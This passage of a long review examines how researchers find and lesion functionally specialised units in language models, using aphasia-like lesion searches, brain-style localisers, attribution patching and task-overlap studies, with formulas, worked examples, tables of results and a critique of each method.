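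The search removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Its target was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type. It tested every head separately and ranked them by how much each removal made the model's story sound like the target. It then removed heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, and finally restored every head whose removal was unnecessary. The researchers tried this on eleven models with two tasks, telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations of model, task and target. In one case, removing 101 heads reduced a fluent Cinderella story to a few broken phrases, although the model still answered that it knew the story.

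The researchers interpret the sets of heads as heavily overlapping circuits for separate language functions. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it also tended to make the story more Wernicke-like.

The overlap is convincing, but the evidence for separate functions is weak. Damaging a grammar circuit should impair grammar whatever the subject. Yet when the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions answered new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of deficit. The lesions did still impair the models, as the median lesioned model answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. The search seems to have found heads that matter for language in general, then selected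 the combination that happened to produce the right flaws in one particular text.

The same researchers also steered intact models, which gave more stable results. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for transcripts of one aphasia type and for control transcripts. On new prompts, the classifier recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 after lesions in the same models. But the steering directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, with a median cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.79 and 0.90. In these models, the two types thus seem to differ slightly in a pattern over many units, more than in a set of heads that one could remove.

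### Why the studies disagree about the likeness to patients

The three groups counted different things. Roll and colleagues included all their lesions, even those with no effect, and treated loops as symptoms. In the October study, loops and other machine failures were classed separately, and the search continued until it produced something else. Fridriksson and colleagues discarded conditions with almost no errors, almost no answers, or errors of nearly all one type. Each exclusion makes the remaining outputs look more human. The tests also differed in their level of detail. A one-word answer can only be wrong in a few ways, so a model is more likely to match a patient on six types of error than on 19 symptoms in running text.

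The measurements could therefore all be correct. Some lesions produce some texts that resemble a patient's, but lesions in general do not produce the combinations of symptoms seen in people. When Roll and colleagues looked for resemblances, they also found some. For example, the average symptoms after key-weight lesions were fairly similar to those of people with anomic aphasia, who have trouble finding words. The October study likewise treats the aphasia types as labels for kinds of failure and does not assume that a model has a Broca's area.

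The disagreement about depth is harder to resolve. Early layers were the most vulnerable in Roll's models and among the most robust in Fridriksson's. In a third study, by Yang and colleagues, models that accept images stopped answering altogether after damage to their early layers. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

The October search also shows the danger of choosing units by the effect that the lesion is supposed to demonstrate. In a stricter design, researchers select the units before lesioning them, for instance with a localiser, and then test the lesion on tasks they didn't use for the selection.

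## How are the units that serve one function found?

Researchers can give a language model the same sentences and non-words that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *The LLM Language Network* with 18 models, ten in each experiment. They chose units only by their responses, then lesioned them and measured the harm on separate tests. The harm therefore did not influence the choice, unlike in the search for a Broca lesion.

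### The localiser, step by step

The materials are 240 sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 non-words such as "momp" and "detlerence". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run all 480 strings through the model, cutting each off after 12 tokens so that they have similar lengths.
2. After every transformer block (a set of attention heads plus a feed-forward layer), record the residual stream at the last token. Each coordinate after each block counts as one unit.
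3. Ignore the signs of the activations, and use a Welch t-test to compare each unit's 240 values for sentences with its 240 values for non-words.
4. Rank all the units by their t-values and keep the top 1%.

The t-value of a unit is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average values for sentences and non-words, $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of strings. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for sentences and 0.6 for non-words, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.09/240 + 0.16/240} \approx 0.032$, so $t$ is about 9.3. If all of this unit's activations were 20 times larger, $t$ would be the same, because the numerator and denominator would both be 20 times larger.

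A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates has $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ units, so the top 1% contains about 1,311 (AlKhamissi and colleagues round down to 1,310). The units are not fully separate, because the residual stream is a running sum. A coordinate usually has similar values after consecutive blocks, but it counts as a new unit each time.

The ranking always produces a top 1%, whether or not the model has anything like a language network. Even if no unit distinguished sentences from non-words, the top 1% would have t-values above roughly 2.3 by chance. So the evidence for a language network has to come from later tests of the selected units.

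### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected units to zero in ten models. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units drawn at random from those they had not selected, repeating the draw three times per model. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and on GLUE, which covers broader understanding of text. The table shows how many percentage points the average score over the three test sets fell.

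| Model | 0.125% removed: language units | 0.125% removed: random units | 1% removed: language units | 1% removed: random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 0.2 | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20.8 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT2-XL | 2.1 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 12.3 | 0.3 | 28.5 | 2.4 |

In Gemma-2B, 0.125% of the units is only 46. After the 1% lesion, four of the ten models scored between 48% and 54% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing gives 50%. An intact Mistral-7B continued the prompt "The quick brown fox" with the lazy dog, as did the same model after a random lesion. Without its language units, it did little except repeat the word "fool".

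These large effects appeared in every model, though the smallest lesion did very little in two of the four models shown. Within GLUE, the models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive, but declined less on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those tests may depend more on other units.

### Four kinds of word string

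The next experiment compared the selected units with the brain's language areas, using four kinds of string that neuroscientists had already tested on people. Ordinary sentences have real words and grammar. Scrambled sentences keep the words but lose the grammar. "Jabberwocky" sentences keep the grammar but replace the main words with invented ones such as "pront", and scrambled Jabberwocky has neither real words nor grammar.

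People's language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and Jabberwocky (grammatical sentences made of invented words), and least to scrambled Jabberwocky. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but random units did not. The language units had been chosen for preferring sentences to non-words, so their strong response to sentences and weak response to scrambled Jabberwocky are not surprising, even though the strings were new. Their responses to scrambled sentences and ordinary Jabberwocky are better evidence because the selection did not determine them. The units also responded less to sums, computer code and random characters than to sentences.

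AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested how well the units predict brain recordings. They fitted a regression that uses the model's activations for a sentence to predict how people's language areas respond to the same sentence, and measured the correlation between predicted and real responses on sentences not used in the fitting. They used two sets of recordings, one from five people who each read 1,000 short sentences and one from 15 people who read passages on various topics.

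The localised units predicted the recordings better than random units only when the regression used few of them. The advantage was significant with up to 0.0625% of a model's units (23 to 128, depending on the model) for the passages and up to 0.25% for the short sentences. With the full 1%, it was not significant for either set, probably because information about a sentence is spread so widely through a model that a thousand random units contain most of what the regression needs. Similarly, the pattern across Haxby's voxels still identified the category without the most responsive ones. The fit to the brain is therefore better evidence for choosing the very highest-ranked units than for setting the size of a language network at 1%.

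### Reasoning and theory of mind

The same method should work for other functions if researchers have a suitable contrast. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a localiser for the brain's multiple demand network, comparing 100 hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a character with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story require readers to keep track of an outdated version of the facts, but only the first kind is about someone's mind. This time, they averaged the activations over all tokens and used ten models trained to follow instructions.

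AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with four possible answers each. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing these units lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 32.1%, while accuracy after random lesions was 41.6%. But in Qwen2.5-3B, both kinds of lesion lowered accuracy from 48.8% to between 39% and 40%. They expected the lesions to do more harm on harder problems, and found this pattern in three of the ten models. Two others could hardly have shown it, because they scored close to the guessing rate of 25% before any lesion.

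Lesioning the theory of mind units had the expected effect in four models. The test stories describe someone moving an object, sometimes while another character is away, and the model has to predict where that character will look for it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, lesioning these units reduced accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 81.0% to 64.5%, while random lesions reduced it to 76.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B, random lesions did more damage, reducing accuracy from 81.8% to 46.9%, compared with 77.1% after lesioning the theory of mind units.

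A lesion can also change which answer a model tends to give without affecting its ability to track beliefs. In Phi-3.5-Mini, both kinds of lesion reduced accuracy on false beliefs from about 51% to 18%, but raised accuracy on true beliefs from 86% to at least 97%. The lesioned model probably just named the object's real location more often, which is the right answer whenever the character saw the object being moved.

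The theory of mind contrast was also much weaker than the language contrast. With ten stories on each side, the top 1% of units would have t-values above about 2.6 even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story. The selected units were more scattered across the layers than the language units, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest may be due to the small number of stories.

### When the bottom units matter more

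Two members of the original team, AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, helped run a larger study of the reasoning and theory of mind localisers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). It covered 11 language models and five models that also accept images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion weights. The researchers removed the top 1% of units and compared the harm with that from removing a random 1% and from removing the 1% with the lowest t-values. Three of the tests were about false beliefs, and three were mainly about mathematics.

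Removing the top units did not cause significantly more harm than both other lesions on any of the six tests. On MATH, removing the bottom units caused significantly more harm than either other lesion. The two localisers also failed to separate their functions. On all three tests of false beliefs, removing the units chosen with sums caused more harm than removing the units chosen with stories about beliefs.

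The bottom units have strongly negative t-values, which means they respond more to the control material, in this case easy sums, and could easily matter for mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues call them the least active units, but a unit that ignores the contrast has a t-value near zero. The study's formula also keeps the signs of the activations, so a unit that responds to hard sums with a large negative activation would end up at the bottom too. The bottom units were therefore a poor control, and their importance for MATH is less surprising than it first seems.

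The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't support the localisers either. The stimuli may be part of the reason. Hard and easy sums also differ in the length of their numbers, so a unit that only registers three-digit numbers would look like a reasoning unit. The scoring was also stricter than the method AlKhamissi and colleagues originally used, which compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers. In the new test, the model had to write the letter of the right answer. A lesion could lower this score by making the model write something other than a letter, even if the model still favoured the right answer.

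### Better stories for theory of mind

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the theory of mind localiser. They also asked whether the same units support *pragmatics*, understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Brain imaging suggests that people use the theory of mind network for pragmatics too.

GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on four kinds of material that had been used to locate this network in people. The material covered false beliefs, communication, moral judgement and economic games. Some contrasting items differed very little. In one pair about a game, both items tell the same story, in which a glitch turns a fair offer into an offer of one euro. The question that follows is what the other player believes about the offer in one item, and how much money that player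 now has in the other.

The selection was also stricter because a unit had to show a statistically significant difference, so a localiser could return fewer than 1% of the units. For some localisers, the researchers compared every target condition with every control condition separately and kept each unit's lowest t-value, which neuroscientists do to exclude regions that respond to just one of the contrasts. As a control lesion, they removed the same number of units with t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units in Jamaa's study.

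The researchers lesioned 20 models and tested each on 19 to 24 sets of questions that it could answer better than chance when intact. Averaged over all models and localisers, removing the theory of mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics by more than the control lesion did. But the control lesion did about three-quarters as much damage in both cases, so most of the harm was not specific to the selected units. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, removing the theory of mind units had an effect of 0.25 on theory of mind, 0.06 more than the control lesion, and 0.30 on pragmatics, 0.07 more than the control.

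Only the localisers based on false beliefs and economic games clearly did more damage than their controls. The one based on communication did not, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, a result the researchers call puzzling. They found no reliable harm to performance on two tests of general language ability, but couldn't establish that pragmatics was harmed more than language.

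Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the selected units serve other skills. Removing the units harmed *entity tracking*, such as remembering which box contains an apple, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Following a story about a false belief also requires remembering where things are and who moved them, so the shared units may have more to do with tracking a situation than with understanding minds. They describe their evidence for shared social reasoning as suggestive, which seems about right.

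### Units for grammatical agreement

Narrower contrasts have given clearer results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the localiser to 67 points of English grammar in seven models. For each point, BLiMP contains 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They selected the 1% of units with the highest t-values for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences.

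They first checked whether the chosen units depended on the particular sentences. When they ran the localiser separately on two halves of the pairs, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the point of grammar, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then removed the units chosen with one half and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for three sizes of lesion.

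| Share of units removed | Localised units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

With 0.5% of units lesioned, the localised lesion did more than five times as much harm as the random one, but at 5% it did only about 1.2 times as much. This drop is probably due largely to the method counting each coordinate of the residual stream as a separate unit at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, a random lesion of 0.5% of units sets about 15% of the coordinates to zero at one layer or another, and a lesion of 5% does this to about 81%. The larger lesion erases so much of what earlier layers added to the stream that the choice of units hardly matters, so small lesions are a much better test of a localiser.

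The averages also hide large differences between models. The 1% lesion lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek's by only 0.8. The grammatical phenomena with the most consistent units were also not the ones most affected by a lesion. So a localiser can select almost the same units every time even if those units aren't important for the task.

The most interesting result is about *agreement*, the matching of one word's form to another's. The next table gives the average percentage of units shared by two points of grammar.

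| Kind of agreement | Shared with the same kind | Shared with other kinds of agreement | Shared with the rest of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl hurt herself") | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Points within other categories that linguists use, such as quantifiers, shared almost no units. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 points, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, was selected for 52. The models thus seem to have no general set of units for grammar, but they do have units that contribute to several kinds of agreement.

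Some of the overlap may reflect a more general response to odd sentences. To check this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units. This is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but for pronouns the difference is only about two percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether removing the shared units harms every kind of agreement. Such harm would be the most direct evidence that these units serve a common function.

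Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found this pattern in other languages, though they tested only Gemma for this part. Its units for agreement in Russian shared about 10% with those for English, compared with about 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72%, while Tamil and Breton shared none.

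### Grouping units without a contrast

A localiser only finds units for functions that the researcher has already thought of, and a badly chosen contrast will select the wrong units. Neuroscientists also use *independent component analysis*, which finds groups of voxels whose activity rises and falls together in recordings of someone doing a task or simply lying in the scanner. It needs no information about what the person is doing. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with units in place of voxels.

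The researcher records the activations of $n$ units at $T$ moments, for instance at $T$ tokens of ordinary text, and arranges them in a table $X$ with one row per moment. The method then approximates this table as a product:

$$X \approx AS$$

Each row of $S$ is a component, a map that gives every unit a weight. The matrix $A$ contains the strength of each component at each moment. The units with the largest weights in a map form a candidate network.

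Suppose a model has four units and two components with the maps $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. The first unit belongs to both components and the fourth to neither. If a token contains the first component at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, the activations are $(3, 1, 2, 0)$. The researcher sees only activations like these and has to recover the maps from them.

The activations alone don't determine the answer, because the maps $(2, 1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, -1, 0)$ can produce exactly the same ones. The method therefore looks for maps that are as statistically independent as possible, meaning that a unit's weight in one map gives no information about its weight in the other. The original pair passes this test. Of the two units in the first network, one belongs to the second network and one doesn't, and the same is true of the two units outside the first network. The alternative pair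 fails, because any unit with a weight of 2 or 0 in its first map must have 0 in its second. (Its maps are uncorrelated, so a method that only removed correlations could have accepted them.)

This can reveal a group of units that nobody would have thought to look for. But the researcher has to choose how many components to extract and find out what each group does, for example by reading the texts that activate it most. The groups also need lesion tests, as localised units do. The method assumes that the components are independent, which may be wrong for functions that share many units, as the different kinds of agreement do.

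### Does the localiser pick units that are merely large?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, a comparison of circuits for different tasks, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise the more basic objection that the original lesion results might not show a language network at all. Language models contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Earlier work had found that merely storing these units' activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If a localiser selects such units, setting them to zero will harm almost everything the model does, including language.

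Hanna and colleagues think that a method based on differences in activation will tend to select outliers because they are large. But size alone doesn't raise the t-value, which stays the same when all of a unit's activations grow by the same factor. The objection is stronger when applied to what the lesion removes. For example, an outlier might have an average activation of 40 for sentences and 39 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. With 240 strings of each kind, this difference gives a t-value of about 5.5, which could be enough to select the unit. The lesion would then remove the entire 40, although only 1 of it is related to the contrast.

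Some of the results fit this explanation. In Gemma-2B, random lesions of 0.125% of units did almost no harm, but random lesions of 1% lowered performance by 9.5 points on average, perhaps because one of the larger samples included a few units that every task depends on. Qwen2.5-3B's collapse on false beliefs after random lesions could have the same cause. The objection is weaker against the results that involve no lesion, such as the models' responses to scrambled and Jabberwocky sentences.

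Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried to rule out that their localiser was just selecting outliers. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled a random half "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser on two separate parts of this material. The two sets of selected units overlapped by about 1%, no more than chance, so the localiser doesn't select the same outliers regardless of the contrast. But one would expect this result from the formula for $t$ alone. The test doesn't show whether a real contrast selects outliers that respond to it slightly, and the researchers did not lesion units chosen with the random labels.

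They also replaced activations with an average instead of zero. The localised lesion then lowered performance by 7.88 points and the random one by 5.82, a much smaller gap than before. However, they used a single average over all units and layers, which was close to zero in five of the seven models. An outlier in those models would still have lost nearly all of its activation.

A convincing control would remove units matched to the localised ones, each from the same layer as its counterpart and with a similar average activation and variance, but with a t-value near zero. If removing the localised units still did more harm to language, the size of their activations could not be the reason. A layer may have too few outliers to match each one, in which case the researcher could leave all outliers out of both lesions and see whether the difference remains. It would also help to replace each unit's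 activation with *that unit's own* average over sentences and non-words. The outlier in the example would then go from 40 to 39.5 on a typical sentence, so the lesion would remove what distinguishes sentences from non-words and leave the rest of the activation in place.

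## Do language models divide into specialised parts as the brain does?

Some of the units a localiser picks may have little effect on the model's output, which could be one reason the localisers for reasoning and theory of mind gave mixed results. Researchers can instead estimate how much each unit affects the answers in a task, repeat this for many tasks, and check whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same units in the model.

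Vision networks gave an early reason to expect such a division. Some regions of the human brain respond mainly to faces, and Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) used artificial networks to investigate why in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. *A tale of two lexica* recounts that a network trained only on faces did worse at recognising objects than one trained on objects, and vice versa. A network trained on both tasks did well at both by separating them. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, its early stages served both tasks, while its final stages had components dedicated to faces. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide adds that the separation was weaker when the second task was recognising food or cars, for which the brain apparently has no specialised region.

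### Estimating the effect of every unit at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for each unit, and the feed-forward layers of a large language model contain more than a million. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. The researcher takes two inputs that differ as little as possible but call for different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (followed by "are") and "The key on the table" (followed by "is"). The model processes both, and a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are unit $i$'s activations for the two inputs, and $L$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", the unit's score is

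$$s_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

Suppose unit P has activations of 2.0 and 0.5, and $L$ rises by 0.4 when P's activation rises by 1. Its score is $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. Unit Q has activations of 3.0 and 1.0, but $L$ rises by only 0.01 when Q's activation rises by 1, so its score is $2.0 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. Q's activation differs more between "keys" and "key" than P's does, but it barely affects the choice of verb.

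The score assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, a - 1)$, and $a$ is 3 for the original input and 0.5 for the alternative. Restoring the original activation raises the later unit's output from 0 to 2. But the derivative at 0.5 is zero, so an estimate made there is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching does overlook important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. They propose calculating how sharply the output curves between the two activations, and distrusting any estimate no larger than the correction for this curvature.

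The error matters more in some models than in others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between the estimates and the true effects in one model. By contrast, another group found a correlation of 0.98 for attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers therefore need to confirm the estimates with real lesions.

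### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest study of this kind comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks from four domains, each of which they matched to a network in the human brain:

- **Language** (8 tasks): mostly grammatical agreement, such as "this" with "boy" and "these" with "boys".
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks): arithmetic, logic and short computer programs, matched to the multiple demand network.
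- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks): for example, whether an object floats or sinks.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks): for example, whether Wei feels proud or ashamed after Ali praises or shames him in front of the class.

They ran these tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where fewer than 60% of pairs met this standard. They then used attribution patching to rank the units of the feed-forward layers at the last token before the answer, and selected the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model.

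To compare the units selected for two tasks, they calculated the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the same measure as the intersection over union that Network Dissection applies to pixels. If addition and subtraction each have 1,000 selected units and share 200 of them, the union contains 1,800 units, so the overlap is 200/1,800, or about 11%, although the tasks share 20% of each set.

The average raw overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram, to make tasks with concentrated and widely spread effects easier to compare. A clustering program using only the overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that largely matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

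Han and colleagues then lesioned the top units for one task. They ran the model on a second task and replaced these units' activations with those from the alternative version of that second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table shows the results by the domain of the selected units.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
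|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language was the most separate domain. Lesions to its units hardly affected reasoning, and lesions to the reasoning units lowered language task scores by only 0.4 points, which is a double dissociation. Social reasoning is the least certain case, because the difference between its two lesion results was not statistically significant.

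Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall average because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks, and therefore about two-thirds of all the pairs within a domain. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within domains falls from 25.9 points to 19.1, which is still much larger than the 2.4 points across domains.

The replacement values also push the model towards the wrong answer, so these losses are larger than those caused by only removing the units' information. Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in Qwen2.5-32B, this time replacing each unit's activation with its mean. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Lesioning each domain's units still did more harm within that domain than outside it. The model evidently has other ways to solve many of these tasks when the selected units are uninformative rather than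 misleading.

### Wording, answers and a model that fails the tasks

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the overlaps might reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the prompts alone, using four measures of similarity. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an agreement of 0.39 with the domains, half that of the unit overlaps. In a regression that controlled for similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted a higher overlap. The effect was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with the sentence-meaning measure. A fair part of the pattern, but not all of it, therefore correlates with what the prompts are about.

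Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both versions of a language item correctly 77% of the time, but for the three kinds of reasoning it did so only 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. It usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlaps within domains were still 2.7 times those across domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was borderline significant. They conclude that the division depends on a model being able to solve the tasks.

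This conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2 is a weak control because it differs from the other models in much more than its success at reasoning. The ratio is also a poor guide to how modular a model is. When Han and colleagues left out the social tasks instead, GPT-2's ratio rose to 4.4, equal to the average for the six large models, although GPT-2 remained well below all six on a measure that accounts for the spread of the overlaps. A large model that fails the same tasks, perhaps one from early in its training, would be a better control.

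Neither control accounts for similarity between the tasks' answers. The similarity measures covered only the prompts, but the selected units are mostly in the middle and later layers, where some may simply raise the logits of numbers or emotion words. If so, two arithmetic tasks would share units because both have numerical answers.

### The choice of tasks and the share of units

Many tasks within a domain are very similar. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks involve adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three numbers, written in digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Three of the eight language tasks test whether "this" or "these" matches a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found especially consistent units for this kind of agreement.

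A few such pairs can raise an average considerably. Eight language tasks form 28 pairs, three of which match one "this" or "these" task with another. If those three overlapped by 50%, the other 25 would have to average only about 5% to give the reported 9.9%. That would still be five times the overlap between language and the other domains, so these similar tasks probably can't explain the whole effect. Han and colleagues also found that arithmetic shares more units with computer code than with physical reasoning, although sums and programs look quite different.

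The share of units also matters, so the next table repeats the comparison for four shares. The column for random sets is calculated from the expected Jaccard overlap between two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of all units, which is about $p/(2 - p)$. The lesion results come from Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Share of units selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
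|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap within domains is more than five times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of units, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%, so the specialisation is strongest among the few units with the largest effects. Even among the top 0.1%, the overlap across domains is about 60 times the chance level, so "largely distinct" is fair only relative to the overlap within a domain.

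When larger shares of units are selected, chance alone can produce a large overlap. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running language models on small devices, selected the 40% most active units for each task and reported an overlap of 24–26% between tasks. Two random sets of that size have a Jaccard overlap of 25%. If the paper used this measure, its tasks shared no more units than expected by chance.

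### Circuits for grammar and for other skills

Hanna and colleagues had asked a similar question and found much weaker evidence of a division. They tested five models with two to eight billion weights on ten main tasks. Five tasks were *formal*, meaning they concerned the form of language, such as agreement or the plural of an invented word. The other five were *functional*, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple.

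They looked for a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that is enough to carry out a task, instead of selecting single units. They scored each connection with a version of attribution patching that averages the derivative over several points between the original and alternative inputs, which reduces the error from a linear approximation. They then added connections in order of importance until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance while everything outside it ran on the alternative input. On average, the circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of all connections.

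The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. A model with a single language network should have shown high overlap among the formal tasks. Much of the overlap came from the feed-forward layers, all of which belonged to every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call these layers a backbone that runs through the whole model.

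They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. If $m$ is the intact model's score on a task, $m_0$ its score on the alternative input and $m_C$ the score with only the circuit working normally, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

A circuit with a value of 1 does the task as well as the whole model, and one with a value of 0 contributes nothing. When circuits were applied to a different task of the same kind, the median value was 0.11 for formal tasks and 0.14 for functional ones. When they were applied to a task of the other kind, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A cluster analysis of these values put all five formal tasks in one group. The two kinds of task therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, although a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal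 task.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because they differ in many ways. Han and colleagues studied larger models, selected far fewer parts and included several near-identical tasks, and each of these choices could make the division look sharper. But they also found limited sharing within the language domain, where an overlap of 9.9% means that two tasks have roughly 18% of their selected units in common. The human brain seems very different, since every area of its language network handles both grammar and word meaning. However, a voxel contains many thousands of cells, so two language tasks could use mostly different cells without fMRI showing it.

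### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, chose their tasks to separate a skill from its vocabulary. One task was to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", another was to calculate "two times one plus three" and answer in words, and a third was to write the expression out in words without calculating it. The ten tasks also included agreement, word meaning and word problems. The researchers tested five models with up to eight billion weights and looked for circuits using the same method as Hanna and colleagues.

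The circuits for calculating in digits and in words overlapped more than most, and each performed fairly well on the other's task. This partly answers the objection to Han's study about numerical answers, since changing the form of both the question and the answer did not produce an unrelated circuit. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out were less similar. Circuits for arithmetic and for language had little overlap, and neither kind performed well on the other's tasks. This held for three ways of setting the circuit's size, although the size affected some details. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a circuit for writing out expressions could also calculate reasonably well when it contained 2.5% of the model's connections. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a circuit of this fixed size included connections the task didn't need.

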